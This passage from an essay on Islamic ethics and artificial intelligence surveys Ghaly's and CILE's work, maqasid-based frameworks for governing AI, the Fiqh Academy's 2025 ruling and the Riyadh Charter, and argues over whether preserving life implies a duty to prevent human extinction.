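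If people may build robots, they also need to know what they owe those robots. Jurists divide creatures into those with souls, meaning humans and animals, and everything else. If the crew of a sinking ship has to lighten it, they must throw goods overboard before animals, however valuable the goods, and humans have the strongest claim to protection. Historically, the law put slaves and animals in an intermediate class, which people could own but had to feed and care for. Ghaly excludes robots from that class because only God gives souls. In his view, a robot remains a tool with a market value, which people can buy, lease or give away. It has no dignity to respect and cannot be liable for damage it causes. A virtuous person will still treat it well, since the Prophet asked for excellence in all things.

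Ghaly sets aside the question of whether future machines might be conscious, because he regards ensoulment as a metaphysical matter outside human control. If God alone gives souls, engineers cannot put one into a robot, but it does not follow that God never would. Ghaly also points out that he knows of no authoritative scholar who counted anything besides humans and animals as ensouled. This is good evidence of what the tradition holds, although the scholars he cites were thinking of ploughs, houses and ships.

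### Who answers for a machine's mistakes

If a machine cannot be liable, a person or an institution has to be. Ghaly examines this problem in medicine in *AI and Healthcare Ethics* (2024), a study for the World Innovation Summit for Health (WISH), a Qatari health-policy body. In his framework, God owns the human body, the patient holds it in trust, and the physician intervenes in it. He argues that AI may influence treatment decisions but lacks the God-given mental capacity that moral responsibility requires. Physicians still need patients' consent and may have to tell them that AI is being used. Patients might donate their data to train AI as charity (sadaqa), on conditions that respect God's authority over the body.

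The study also considers whether everyone involved, including developers and licensing bodies, should share liability for an injury, or whether institutions should carry it. Both models are relevant to AI fatwas. Under the second, a council of scholars could accept liability for a chatbot's rulings. But unlike a hospital, which can pay an injured patient, the council would have no obvious way to compensate someone who had fasted or prayed wrongly for years on its advice.

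Ghaly does not accept AI as a substitute for humans in worship. A robot might recite the Qur'an better than many imams, but Ghaly argues that it could not lead the prayer, because an imam must be a living human with duties to God. He repeated the point in The Peninsula's *Qatar Foundation experts explore the role of AI in Islam* (2025), where he classed AI as an inanimate object. Such objects rank below humans, animals and plants in the Islamic moral order, even though AI sometimes outperforms people. AI can help teach a child to pray but cannot pray in the child's place.

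### Values and trust at the 2024 winter school

In September 2024 CILE held an online winter school with the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Speakers from Cambridge discussed regulation, disinformation, colonialism and the myths that influence AI research (CILE, 2024). On the last day students presented their own work on subjects including pharmacy, brain-computer interfaces and the neglect of Islamic AI ethics in Malaysia.

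Ghaly spoke about what makes humans unique. Engineers modelled artificial neural networks on human neurons, and he asked what this imitation means for the intellect, on which religious accountability depends. Participants discussed whether human vulnerability could be a defence against AI's encroachments. That idea deserves more attention than the report of the event gave it, because a defence of human uniqueness based on vulnerability, unlike one based on intelligence, does not weaken as machines improve.

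Samer Rashwani, who teaches applied Islamic ethics at HBKU, argued that an AI system has no consciousness in the human sense, but that the values designers build into its instructions reflect deliberate choices with moral consequences. He wanted designers to draw on Islamic values, particularly justice, human dignity and stewardship. He also wanted to limit AI to collecting data and checking facts, so that people would keep making the moral decisions. These two proposals are in tension, because if a system's instructions carry values, they also affect which facts it collects and which it treats as relevant. A judge who receives a machine's summary of a case may make the final decision herself and still miss what the machine left out.

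Mutaz Alkhatib, who teaches the methods and history of Islamic ethics at the same university, spoke about the "AI mufti". He accepted that AI could make fatwas quicker and easier to obtain, but said that questioners would lose personal contact with a scholar and could not see how the system reached its answer. He added that the system's data might be biased and that the mufti's own moral responsibility would weaken. Alkhatib concluded that AI may help spread rulings but should not replace a trained mufti's judgement. He proposed human oversight, transparent algorithms and measures against bias, so that people could keep trusting the fatwas they receive.

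AbuTaleb and colleagues later reached nearly the same conclusion by ranking interests, whereas Alkhatib starts from the relationship between a mufti and the person who consults him. If that person cannot reach a mufti, she has no such relationship to lose, and much of Alkhatib's argument against the machine no longer applies, though bias and answers that nobody can explain are still dangers.

### IslamGPT and the 2025 conference

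CILE's *Transforming Islamic Studies in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) describes IslamGPT 1.0, a planned language model for Arabic sources in Islamic studies that the same three scholars are also helping to build. Ghaly leads the project, and Rashwani and Alkhatib are among its principal investigators. A Qatari research grant funds the project from April 2024 to April 2027. The team plans to annotate every paragraph of its sources with details such as its author, historical context and discipline. The system will search these texts by similarity of meaning and base its answers on the annotated documents, which should reduce invented material.

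Such annotation would make false citations easier to catch, but it would not show whether a genuine ruling fits the asker's case. Misapplied rulings are the kind of error AbuTaleb and colleagues fear most from newer models. The project is consistent with Alkhatib's position as long as only researchers use the tool. If the university opened it to the public, people would probably ask it about their own problems, as users of the assistant Ansari already do.

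Alkhatib has since joined computer scientists in reviewing the whole field. In *Advances in AI Systems on Islamic Knowledge Capabilities*, Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues observe that Muslims increasingly reach their sources through AI, while research on its knowledge of those sources remains fragmented. Another HBKU project aims to develop an Islamic fact-checking system to counter misinformation. The university lists the project's core values as truthfulness, fairness, dignity and restraint. The designers chose to work from these virtues rather than from the preservation of intellect, which would have been an obvious basis for the project.

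CILE's largest public event on AI was a conference at HBKU on 28 and 29 September 2025. The centre designed the programme and selected the speakers, according to CILE's *HBKU’s Wamdha Newsletter Dedicates Special Edition to AI Ethics Conference*. The six themes were healthcare, urban design, security, education, finance and work. Skoltech's *AI Ethics conference held in Qatar by Hamad Bin Khalifa University* (2025) reports that partners included two Qatari ministries and UNESCO. Ghaly's welcome message in CILE's *AI Ethics* (2025) warns that the ethics of AI is "not merely a mathematical calculation of technical benefits and harms". A jurist who practises fiqh al-muwazanat could agree, since he has no common unit for measuring benefits and harms. Elmahjub's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* finds support in Islamic jurisprudence both for maximising utility and for refusing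 to make it the only measure.

The conference ended with a call for a unified and culturally inclusive framework for AI, according to Bernama's *Hamad Bin Khalifa University Conference Leads Global Dialogue* (2025). Those two aims are in tension. At the winter school a year earlier, participants had asked whether a global, value-free framework was feasible, and a speaker from Cambridge had criticised AI laws for ignoring differences between places. A list of shared goods is one way to unify a framework without erasing those differences. Padela recommends the objectives to policymakers for roughly this reason, though the conference organisers did not base their programme on them.

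CILE followed the conference with a seminar on four recent books about AI. Ghaly and Rashwani opened the seminar (HBKU, *Seminal Texts in AI Ethics*, 2025). The books covered the status of robots, data science, political philosophy and labour, and their authors came from universities in the United States and Austria and from a European trade union institute. The choice of books suits a centre that wants Islamic and secular ethicists to talk to each other, but it may also explain why the vocabulary of the objectives is so rare at its AI events.

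### The missing test and the missing subject

Ghaly's article on work never uses the term maqasid al-sharia. CILE's report of the winter school describes no test of an AI system by the five objectives, and no session title in HBKU's *AI Ethics*, the programme of the 2025 conference, mentions them. Individual speakers may have mentioned the objectives in passing. In WISH's published summary, Ghaly's medical study focuses on accountability and consent, although much of it would fit naturally under the preservation of life.

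The centre loses little by this in the cases it has studied most. The objective of preserving life requires a hospital to prevent deaths, but it does not settle whether the surgeon or the software company should pay when an AI system overlooks a tumour. A jurist needs rules about responsibility to decide that. The objectives would be more useful for choosing between policies. A health ministry that can afford either AI diagnosis or more ambulances has to decide which would protect life better, and rules of liability give it little help because it has not yet wronged anyone.

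Human extinction is just as hard to find in CILE's work on AI, and no conference session has it or the loss of human control over AI as its stated topic. Speakers may have touched on dangers of that scale, since the opening plenary had "the Future of Humanity" in its title and another plenary dealt with AI in war. At the winter school, Kanta Dihal of Imperial College London discussed Prometheus and the Golem, old stories about creators and their fear of losing control. According to CILE, she was interested in how such stories influence researchers and policymakers, which is a different question from how likely they are to come true.

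Extinction also poses a particular problem for an ethics of accountability, because a court can make a company pay for an injury only if someone survives to bring the case. The same is true of every scheme of shared or institutional liability that Ghaly considers. Accountability to God does not depend on survivors, and a developer who knowingly risked everyone's life would have to answer for it in the next world even if the disaster never happened. Ghaly's premises support that conclusion, though he has applied them to injured patients and lost jobs rather than to extinction.

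## Frameworks from other scholars and official bodies

Scholars elsewhere use the objectives more in their work on AI than Ghaly and his colleagues do. Since 2023, writers in Malaysia, Nigeria, Indonesia and Iraq have proposed judging AI by the five necessities, and most conclude that people may use it under human supervision. Because their conclusions are so similar, it is more useful to compare how each author reasons from an objective to a verdict on a particular system. A regulator who adopted one of these frameworks would have to repeat that reasoning for systems its author never considered.

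### Sorting AI by how people use it

*Exploring Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence Research for Islamic Ethical Guidelines* (2023), by Nawi, Khamis and three other researchers at universities in Malaysia and Brunei, sorts examples from published research by whether people use AI well, overuse it or misuse it. Its categories come from AI4People, a 2018 ethical framework by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and others, which pairs four benefits of AI with four dangers. AI can help people develop their abilities or make their skills worthless. It can give them more power to act or let them escape responsibility. It can increase what a society can do or reduce human control. It can also bring people together or erode their ability to decide for themselves.

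The good uses include surgical robots and a robot that encourages disabled children during therapy. The cases of overuse and misuse include employers replacing their workers, the exploitation of voters' personal data, and China's use of facial recognition against the Uyghurs. They also include a fatal crash in which Tesla's self-driving software failed to distinguish the white side of a lorry from the sky behind it.

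Nawi and colleagues sort these examples without using the objectives, which they recommend only as the basis for a future guideline. They have therefore already judged an example when they label it "overuse" or "misuse". If an employer replaces half of his clerks with software, someone has to decide how much the lost wages count against a cheaper service before calling it overuse. The preservation of property could frame that decision, since both the wages and the savings are wealth, but Nawi and colleagues leave it to whoever writes the guideline.

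Floridi's framework also covers underuse, which happens when fear or ignorance keeps a society from benefiting from AI. Nawi and his co-authors describe this danger but leave it out of their analysis. A jurist would have good reason to include it, because al-Shatibi obliged people to secure each of the five goods as well as to protect it. A hospital, for example, may fail to preserve life by refusing a reliable diagnostic tool out of suspicion, just as it does by trusting a bad one.

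Their account of the ranks also differs from the classical one. They write that neglecting a need affects most people, while neglecting a refinement affects a small group. Earlier jurists separated the two by how much hardship people suffer. Speech-recognition software that fails for people who stammer affects relatively few users, but those who need it to reach their bank or doctor suffer real hardship. Software that works for them is therefore a need under the classical test, but only a refinement if ranked by the number of people affected. The classical test is better for AI, whose errors often fall on small groups.

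### Matching applications to objectives

Kannike and Fahm (2025), who teach at two Nigerian universities, apply the objectives to cases in *Exploring the Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Ethical Perspective*. They begin with two moral values, the oneness of God (tawhid) and excellence (ihsan). They then add justice (adl), the objectives and juristic preference (istihsan), which gives a jurist some flexibility when a strict reading of the rules would produce a bad result. In their view, AI that improves healthcare, education or access to finance agrees with the objectives, while AI that invades privacy, entrenches bias or destabilises society conflicts with them.

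Most AI systems serve some objectives of sharia and harm others, as Kannike and Fahm's cases show. Self-driving cars could prevent accidents, which would preserve life. When a crash is unavoidable, Kannike and Fahm want the software to cause the least possible harm and never to favour one person over another because of race or social status. But the cars would also put professional drivers out of work, which harms the preservation of wealth. Kannike and Fahm therefore call for retraining, redistribution and a gradual introduction of the technology.

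This argument supports retraining and redistribution more clearly than it supports gradual introduction. If self-driving cars are safer, every year of delay protects incomes but lets more people die, and a jurist who puts life before property would introduce the cars quickly and compensate the drivers. Delay is easier to defend if nobody yet knows whether the cars are safer. The paper's advice is not conditional on evidence about safety, although the answer depends on it.

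In Kannike and Fahm's hospital case, the preservation of life is a reason both for and against using an AI diagnostic system. Such a system can reduce errors, but it may also raise the cost of treatment and exclude poorer patients. When the hospital's system misdiagnosed people, nobody could easily determine who was responsible. Kannike and Fahm name neither the hospital nor its country and give no error rates, so the case illustrates the problem but does not show its scale.

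Their third case, an Islamic investment firm, depends on Islamic law's prohibition of gharar, or excessive uncertainty in a transaction. They fear that predictive models whose workings investors cannot see will introduce it. Human analysts also make uncertain forecasts, so the objection must be that the investors cannot tell what risk they are accepting. The preservation of property alone would not have been grounds for this objection, and might even have favoured the firm, since its algorithms reportedly increased its profits.

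### Writing controls for each objective

Jassim (2025), in *The objectives of Islamic law and its keeping pace with technological developments*, goes further towards rules that an official could enforce. Jassim works for the Sunni Endowment Office in the Iraqi province of Nineveh. He begins with seven conditions for anyone who appeals to the objectives:

1. The objective must rest on scripture and cannot override a definitive text.
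2. It cannot undermine the law's general principles and maxims.
3. The benefit must be real, as experience, custom or a broad survey of cases can show.
4. A jurist must give up a benefit that brings a greater harm.
5. Necessities come before needs and refinements, and public interests before private ones.
6. The means must be lawful.
7. The jurist must consider changes of time and place, but only on questions open to ijtihad.

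Under these conditions, a ministry that wanted to approve a surveillance system on the grounds that it preserves life would have to show that the system prevents deaths, that it does not cause greater harm, and that the police use it lawfully.

Jassim then argues that governments may regulate AI, based on sadd al-dharai and a maxim that requires a ruler's decisions to serve the public interest. Finally, he draws up a table of objectives, the fields each one covers, and the controls it requires. Under religion, AI may assist muftis but not replace them, and nobody should use it to generate sermons without a scholar's supervision. Under life, he requires human supervision in diagnosis and surgery and wants to limit addictive algorithms and robots that replace human company. Under property, he targets fraud and market manipulation. The entries for lineage deal with genetic modification and assisted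 reproduction, and under intellect he mainly prohibits unreliable research and falsified data.

A developer could act on many of these controls, unlike a general call to respect the objectives. But Jassim does not derive them from his seven conditions. For example, he requires doctors to supervise diagnostic software without asking what evidence would justify less supervision. If a system outperformed the doctors who check it, his third and fourth conditions might support relaxing the rule, but the table would still require supervision. He does not explain whether the conditions or the table should take precedence.

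Masnih Mustapa presented her Maqasid-Driven Ethical AI Framework at an Islamic conference in Borneo in 2025. According to As Salamah, in *Integration of AI (Artificial Intelligence) Tecnology in Islamc-Based Counseling*, the framework is meant to help society understand AI and manage it responsibly. It links familiar problems in AI ethics to Islamic principles. Privacy is linked to intellect and life because its loss threatens people's dignity and safety, and bias to justice because poorly controlled systems may marginalise women, minorities and disabled people. As Salamah also wants Islamic values to guide every phase of development, so that assessment starts before the product is finished.

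Such pairings identify what is at stake but cannot settle a case that involves several goods at once. This will often happen in Islamic counselling, the field that interests As Salamah. A chatbot that answers a distressed person may protect her life, but it may also store her confession on a company's servers and lead her to rely on a machine for decisions she used to make herself. To decide whether to offer the service, an assessor would need a method of weighing these goods, such as the one AbuTaleb and colleagues propose.

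### The same harm under different objectives

Scholars also disagree about which objective a given harm violates. Loss of privacy falls under intellect and life in As Salamah's framework, but under life alone in Jassim's. Kannike and Fahm treat it as an injury to dignity and personal autonomy without assigning it to any one of the five objectives, and it would fall under honour in Attia's longer list. Jassim lists false information under life because it can cause panic, whereas *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Maqāṣid Al-Sharīa's Perspective* connects it with intellect.

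Where an author places privacy among the maqasid matters when privacy conflicts with another good. It hardly matters when there is no such conflict, since every author condemns an app that sells its users' medical records for profit. But suppose a government wants to scan everyone's private messages to prevent bombings. If privacy belongs to the protection of life, the government has to compare the lives it hopes to save with the lives that surveillance may endanger. If privacy belongs to honour, which many jurists do not count as a necessity, the government can easily justify the scanning. An author can classify privacy in half a sentence, without discussing such conflicts.

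An assessor can reduce this problem by describing the harm before naming the objectives it affects. The description would cover who suffers, how badly, for how long and whether anyone can repair the damage. Two jurists who classify privacy differently could at least agree on that description.

Elmahjub's 2023 paper on AI in Islamic ethics, which calls for "pluralist ethical benchmarking", treats utility as one standard among several. An assessor who followed this approach could report two results for the same system. Facial recognition that tracks one minority might do well on total benefit, if it prevented enough crime, and still fail because it treats innocent people as suspects. A single overall score would hide this conflict, but even with both results, someone still has to decide whether a system that fails one test may go ahead. *Philosophy and Technology* published a *Commentary on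 Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* the same year.

### Thirty-nine incidents that affected religion

Soleh Hasan Wahid's study in the *Journal of Islamic and Muslim Studies* combines computational risk assessment with classical Islamic theory to examine 39 AI incidents that affected religion. For each one, he considered which objectives it violated, whether it threatened a necessity or a need, and how serious the damage (mafsada) was.

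Algorithmic discrimination and religious misinformation were the most common risks, together making up more than a third of the 39 cases. In other cases, AI distorted the image of religious figures, people relied on it too heavily in religious matters, or religious institutions misused automation. Facebook's moderation system, the Chinese government's surveillance AI and OpenAI's language models appeared most often.

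Wahid found that almost all the incidents violated several objectives at once, particularly religion, life and freedom. Most threatened necessities, and the rest threatened needs. He rated the damage from moderate to critical.

These risks cannot be ranked by the number of objectives violated, because nearly every incident violates several. The ranks of interest help only a little more, since most incidents fall in the highest rank, necessity. A moderation system that wrongly deletes a sermon and a surveillance system that helps police detain worshippers could both count as violations of religion and freedom at that rank, though few people would consider them equally grave.

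The study's design makes some of this overlap likely. Wahid selected incidents because they affected religion, which helps explain why so many of them violate the preservation of religion. Freedom is not among the classical five objectives, and each added objective is one more that an incident can violate. The necessities also depend on one another, so an assessor who follows the connections far enough can link almost any serious harm to several objectives.

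Life is the least expected of the three. Surveillance and hate propaganda can lead to detention and violence, but a chatbot's mistake about a prophet's biography seldom endangers anyone. If a coder counts remote effects on life, that category becomes much less useful for separating deadly incidents from offensive ones. A stricter rule would record only the objectives that an incident directly harmed and list possible later effects separately. Two people could then code the same incidents independently to see how often they agreed.

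Wahid's ratings of the damage are more promising for ranking because they vary. But they cover only the severity of past incidents, and a ranking also needs to account for how likely each kind of incident is, how many people it would affect, and whether they could recover. Raw counts are a poor guide to likelihood. Facebook moderates so many posts that its system could cause many incidents even with a low error rate, and a government's surveillance may do great harm that never becomes public.

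The study is more useful on causes. Most of the incidents were accidents, caused by bias or errors in systems already in use, while some involved people who intended to discriminate or spread religious hatred. A law that punished only malicious users would miss most of these cases. Developers would also have to monitor their systems after release, and someone would have to make them fix the problems they found. Wahid recommends guidelines from religious authorities, policy reform, ethical design and education. The finding about accidents most supports ethical design, provided developers keep testing after release.

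### How close the frameworks come to extinction

No list of past incidents can include human extinction, so a method based on such lists would give extinction no weight, however likely it became. The other authors can consider dangers that have not yet happened. Below is the gravest danger each of them raises, or the one closest to a loss of human control.

| Proposal | Danger | Response |
|---|---|---|
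| Nawi and colleagues | Superintelligent AI beyond human control | An Islamic guideline for AI research |
| Kannike and Fahm | Automated decisions that people neither understand nor consent to | Oversight by scholars and AI specialists |
| Jassim | Autonomous weapons that violate humanitarian norms | Ethical limits on military AI |
| As Salamah, drawing partly on Mustapa | Passive people who depend on automated systems | AI that strengthens people's own thinking |

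Only Nawi and colleagues discuss a loss of control over AI as a whole. They define artificial superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in every field, and mention the fear, familiar from the *Terminator* films, that it could destroy humanity. They also report that Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Steve Wozniak worry about such systems, and that Stephen Hawking warned of AI escaping human control. Writing in 2023, they saw no evidence that AI with human-like thought and emotion could exist before 2050. Their recommendation does not mention superintelligence, and they never argue that the preservation of life requires preventing it.

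Their categories would make that argument awkward. "Overuse" and "misuse" describe what people do with a tool, but the danger Hawking described comes from a system that acts against the wishes of its builders, who may have used it carefully and for a good purpose. Reduced human control, one of the four dangers in Floridi's framework, fits that danger better. But the examples Nawi and his co-authors give under that heading are terrorism, weapons and the surveillance of the Uyghurs, in which some people remain in control and use AI to harm others.

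The autonomous weapons Jassim discusses raise the same issue on a smaller scale. A weapon that selects its own targets might kill civilians because its commander wanted it to or because it malfunctioned. Jassim proposes limits on how armies use AI, which address deliberate killing more directly than malfunction. He demands strict safety measures for self-driving vehicles and heavy machinery because of technical errors, a concern closer to malfunction.

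*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a study listed by United Arab Emirates University, derives a set of requirements from the Prophet's Sunna and the objectives, including "safety, control, and responsibility" and environmental sustainability. A requirement of control could apply to a superintelligence as written, because a system that nobody can stop or correct would fail it. Applying this requirement is simpler than weighing the system's promised benefits against a disaster of unknown likelihood. But it is hard to say how much control is enough, since developers cannot fully predict or explain even the systems people use today.

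In *Artificial Intelligence, Religious Authority, and Digital Governance*, Abdullah (2026) studies how generative AI and recommendation algorithms shape the production, consumption and justification of religious knowledge. He focuses on Muslim minorities in Western Europe, who need translations and quick answers and whose local religious authority is fragmented. Many individually harmless answers can gradually change whom a community trusts, damaging knowledge without any misuse or dramatic failure. A framework that judges one application at a time is likely to miss this slow damage.

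### The Fiqh Academy and the Riyadh Charter

Official bodies have been more willing to permit AI than to say which dangers should rule it out. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists within the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, considered AI at its session in Doha from 4 to 8 May 2025. *Faith & Technology*, an article about Islamic positions on AI, quotes the decision: "The default ruling regarding the development and use of artificial intelligence is permissibility".

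A default of permissibility places the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict AI. A company can build a new model without a jurist's approval, and a critic has to show that the model violates a rule or causes harm. The default is compatible with the maxim that preventing harm takes precedence over securing benefit, because it applies only until someone identifies a relevant harm. The two principles can still lead to different policies when the evidence is uncertain. A jurist who requires proof of harm will let developers continue, while one who requires only a serious possibility of harm may stop them.

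The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) begins by citing three of the Academy's earlier decisions, on moral rights, smart contracts, and whether people may pray behind an imam whom they follow by telephone, radio or television. The decision on prayer is related to Ghaly's question about robot imams, but a broadcast imam is still a living person, so a ruling about distance would not decide whether a machine could lead the prayer. Judging by their titles, none of the three decisions deals with a technology that threatens life.

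The Academy's council also reviewed the *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World*. ICESCO, the Islamic world's intergovernmental organisation for education, science and culture, wrote it with the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA). According to its published record (ICESCO and SDAIA, 2026), 53 ICESCO member countries approved the charter in March 2025. At the Academy's session two months later, it was praised as a moral and strategic compass that makes up for international charters that do not fully reflect Islamic values.

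That praise sets a high standard. Ghaly's complaint about the vague Saudi principles of 2022 also applies to a charter for the Islamic world unless the charter changes a decision, for instance by forbidding something that secular principles allow. Texts that dozens of governments can approve tend to use general language, so such a provision is harder to agree on. Approval alone also does not change any country's law.

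AbuTaleb and colleagues recommend involving scholars before anyone writes rules. Here the order was almost the reverse, because governments approved a charter first and the jurists reviewed it when they prepared their own ruling. This need not make either document worse, since a government may have consulted jurists at home. But the Academy gave its opinion on a policy that most Muslim governments had already accepted.

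### Islamic ethics and policy in Malaysia

A participant at CILE's 2024 winter school chose the neglect of Islamic AI ethics in Malaysia as a subject. Yet Malaysia seems a likely place to turn these ideas into national policy. It has a Muslim majority, its Ministry of Higher Education funded the study by Nawi and colleagues, and much of the research on the objectives and AI comes from the region. Nawi and colleagues' paper suggests several reasons for the neglect, though they did not set out to explain it.

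One explanation is the kind of AI research that Malaysians were doing. The paper's examples are models that predict water quality, sunlight and the output of solar panels. According to the paper, such work does not involve the public in the way that robots, drones and driverless cars do abroad. Policymakers therefore have little reason to consult a jurist about it. This explanation is weaker now that anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot for religious advice, regardless of what Malaysian laboratories are studying.

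Another reason is that scientists and religious scholars have, according to Nawi and colleagues, long worked separately. Nawi and colleagues hope an Islamic guideline will reconnect the two groups. But people who rarely meet will find it hard to write that guideline, and a ministry in a hurry can more easily adapt an existing foreign document. Nawi and colleagues describe their work as a foundation for a framework that others still have to develop, so in 2023 they had no finished text to offer the ministry.

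Officials may also think they already have most of the content of a maqasid framework. Nawi and his co-authors summarise five principles that a House of Lords committee proposed for Britain in 2018. AI should serve the common good, work intelligibly and fairly, and respect privacy. Everyone should have the chance to learn about it, and nobody should give it autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. A jurist could connect each principle with one of the objectives of sharia, for example by saying that education preserves the intellect, but this would add little for an official who had already adopted the principles.

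Islamic ethics would add most on questions the British principles do not cover, such as whether software may write a Friday sermon, how much uncertainty an investor may accept under Islamic law, and which uses of AI in assisted reproduction a Muslim couple may choose. Each of these questions is covered by Jassim's framework or by Kannike and Fahm's. A Malaysian ministry could therefore keep general principles for all AI systems and ask jurists for specific rules in religious services, Islamic finance and family medicine.

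A wider role would require more agreement about the objectives, because Malaysia has a large non-Muslim population. Nawi and colleagues argue that the objectives protect people's rights whatever their religion. That is easier to accept if preserving religion means freedom of belief, as it did for Ibn Ashur, than if it includes punishing apostasy, as it did for al-Ghazali. A national AI policy that cited this objective would have to specify which meaning applies before officials could decide, for example, whether a chatbot may help a Muslim user who is thinking of leaving the faith.

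## Preservation of life and human extinction

The scholars who have applied the preservation of life to hospital software, driverless cars and weapons have not extended it to human extinction. An argument that did so would go as follows:

1. Life is one of the five necessities.
2. Preserving life means warding off threats to it as well as punishing killers.
3. The duty covers humanity as a whole as well as each person.
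4. Extinction would end every human interest that the law protects.
5. Advanced AI carries a real risk of causing extinction.
6. Muslims therefore have a duty to help prevent it, plausibly a communal one (fard kifaya).

Jurists agree on the first step. The most useful source for the next three is the Arabic edition of Musa Furber's *Obligations to Future Generations* (2012). Furber, a jurist who trained in Damascus and Cairo, asks what the living owe to people who do not yet exist, and bases his answer mainly on Ibn Ashur.

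### Preventing deaths

Al-Ghazali gave retaliation for murder as an example of preserving life. Ibn Ashur, in the passage Furber quotes, calls retaliation the weakest way to preserve life, because it comes after the death and makes up for only part of the loss. He thinks preventing deaths matters more, and gives the example of fighting epidemics. He notes that the caliph Umar kept his army out of Syria because of the plague of Amwas.

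The plague example matters for AI because a system that escapes its builders' control, like a plague, can endanger life without anyone intending harm. On Ibn Ashur's account, people still have to guard against it.

Umar had reports of people dying, whereas no AI system has come close to wiping out humanity, so a jurist assessing AI must also decide how likely a harm must be before it counts. Umar's precaution also required little sacrifice, but halting the most advanced AI could mean losing lives that the technology might have saved.

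### One life and all lives

Much of the Islamic law of killing protects people as individuals. A murdered man's life has the same protection whether or not he was useful to anyone. His family may demand retaliation or forgive the killer, but a species has no heirs who could bring such a claim. Someone could accept all of this law and still think human extinction would be no worse than the billions of deaths it involved.

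According to Furber, Ibn Ashur holds that people must preserve lives both individually and collectively, because the world is made up of individuals and each has qualities that some part of it depends on. He also describes the law's general purpose as keeping the world in order and stopping people from destroying one another. But as Furber admits, Ibn Ashur never lists the existence of the species as a separate objective. His reason for protecting the whole is that it consists of individuals, which doesn't show that the whole has any value beyond theirs.

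Al-Ghazali allowed the number of people at risk to change a ruling. In *al-Mustasfa*, he imagines an enemy army that advances behind Muslim captives and will overrun the Muslims and kill them all unless the defenders shoot. He lets them shoot, although the captives will die. Yet he does not let the passengers of a sinking boat throw one of them overboard, because that would save only a limited group. He allows killing an innocent person only if the interest at stake is necessary, certain and universal.

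By "universal" al-Ghazali meant the whole Muslim community, which is easily extended to all of humanity. Someone who believed that a laboratory was about to end the world might misuse the example to justify killing its staff. Al-Ghazali's requirement of certainty rules that out, because nobody is certain about AI in this way. Milder measures, such as licensing or a ban on certain experiments, need not meet so strict a test because they kill no one.

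People are most likely to quote Qur'an 5:32 on this subject. In it, God tells the Children of Israel that if anyone kills a person, except in retaliation for murder or for spreading corruption in the land, it is as if he had killed all mankind, and if anyone saves a life, it is as if he had saved all mankind. The comparison only works if killing all mankind is the worst killing imaginable, so the verse presupposes that extinction would be terrible.

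Read literally, Qur'an 5:32 equates killing one person with killing all of humanity, so it does not establish that extinction is worse than a single murder. Mujahid, one of the earliest commentators, is said to have explained that a murderer's punishment in hell would be no greater if he had killed everyone. On that reading, the verse concerns the killer's guilt. A ministry choosing between two safety programmes needs to compare losses, and for that purpose the verse gives no reason to prefer a programme that protects humanity over one that protects a single village. It does give a reason to distrust anyone who treats a few lives as negligible because humanity's future is at stake.

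Quran 5:32 likens unjustly killing one person to killing all of humanity, and saving one person to saving all of humanity. The second half may be more relevant to AI risk than the first, because a laboratory accident is not murder, but people can still save lives by preventing it.

### Unborn generations

Many secular writers consider human extinction much worse than other disasters because it would also prevent all future generations from being born. A war that killed half of humanity would still leave people to rebuild. Whether a jurist can agree depends on whether the preservation of life covers people who have not yet been born.

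People who would never be born fit awkwardly under the preservation of life. A person who is never conceived has not been killed, and it's hard to say who has suffered the loss. The preservation of lineage is more promising if lineage means having offspring, as al-Raysuni insists. Furber quotes Ibn Ashur's view that if people stopped having children the species would dwindle and fade away, so preserving offspring is equivalent to preserving life. Ibn Ashur cites Lot's accusation that his people "cut off the way" (29:29), which on one of two interpretations refers to procreation. The preservation of lineage also covers dangers that the preservation of life might miss, such as an AI-designed virus that would end humanity by leaving everyone sterile but otherwise healthy.

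Doctors have come to read the objective similarly. In the lecture *Preservation of Progeny*, Kasule (2025), a professor of epidemiology and bioethics in Riyadh, holds that health care serves this objective through proper care in pregnancy and childbirth and by helping children grow into healthy adults who can reproduce. These duties concern particular mothers and children, but they already extend one generation beyond the patient, since a child's future fertility matters for children who do not yet exist.

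Furber also argues that the other objectives make no sense without human beings. Muslims hold that the law suits all people in every time and place, that the community must apply it, and that Islam must continue, none of which is possible if nobody is left. This argument is weaker than it looks. A hospital's rules presuppose patients, but nobody has to keep people ill so that the rules can apply. Similarly, the duty to preserve religion might mean only that whoever exists should be able to practise it. Furber's best answer is that "preservation" implies continuity into the future, which is plausible for religion but less so for property. Ibn Ashur's remark about offspring avoids this problem because he treats the dwindling of the species as itself the harm.

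Furber also faces a difficulty with consequences. The examples al-Shatibi used to show that jurists must consider an act's consequences mostly concern individuals and the near future. Furber therefore collects cases in which the first Muslims gave something up for later generations:

- An angel offered to crush the people of Mecca between two mountains, and the Prophet refused, hoping that some of their descendants would worship God alone.
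- Abu Bakr, the first caliph, had the Qur'an collected in writing after many who knew it by heart had died in battle.
- Umar would not divide the conquered farmland of Iraq among those present, because nothing would be left for the people who came after them.

Most of these cases concern what to leave to descendants whose existence everyone takes for granted. The story of the angel is the closest to a case of extinction, because killing the Meccans would have prevented their descendants from being born. The Prophet counted the possibility that those descendants might worship God as a reason for mercy. But the Meccans' own lives were also at stake, so the story does not show that the unborn would have been a sufficient reason on their own.

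Furber thinks that the more distant a generation is, the less likely it is to exist, and that at some point its necessities no longer outrank even the refinements of the living. He also warns that if every future generation counted equally, the living could never use more than they strictly needed. He directs these objections at Muslim environmentalists who want each generation to save resources for all later ones. The objections have less force against preventing extinction, which does not require endless saving. It would also be odd to care less about our descendants' survival because they might not survive. Even a jurist who counted only the next three generations would have billions of people to consider.

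This subject is fairly new to Islamic law. The Tabah Foundation's English summary of *Obligations to Future Generations* concedes that the law's basic principles on it are "not developed enough" to guide Muslims yet. Anyone who wants to base an AI policy on those principles would first have to develop them further.

The fourth step also needs a correction. Extinction would end every interest people have in this world, but not their interest in salvation, because Muslims believe that the dead will be raised and judged. It would also end the chance for anyone else to be born, worship God and be saved. When secular writers count the happiness that future people would have missed, a jurist could add their worship, though he cannot know how many of them would have been saved.

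### The objection from the end of the world

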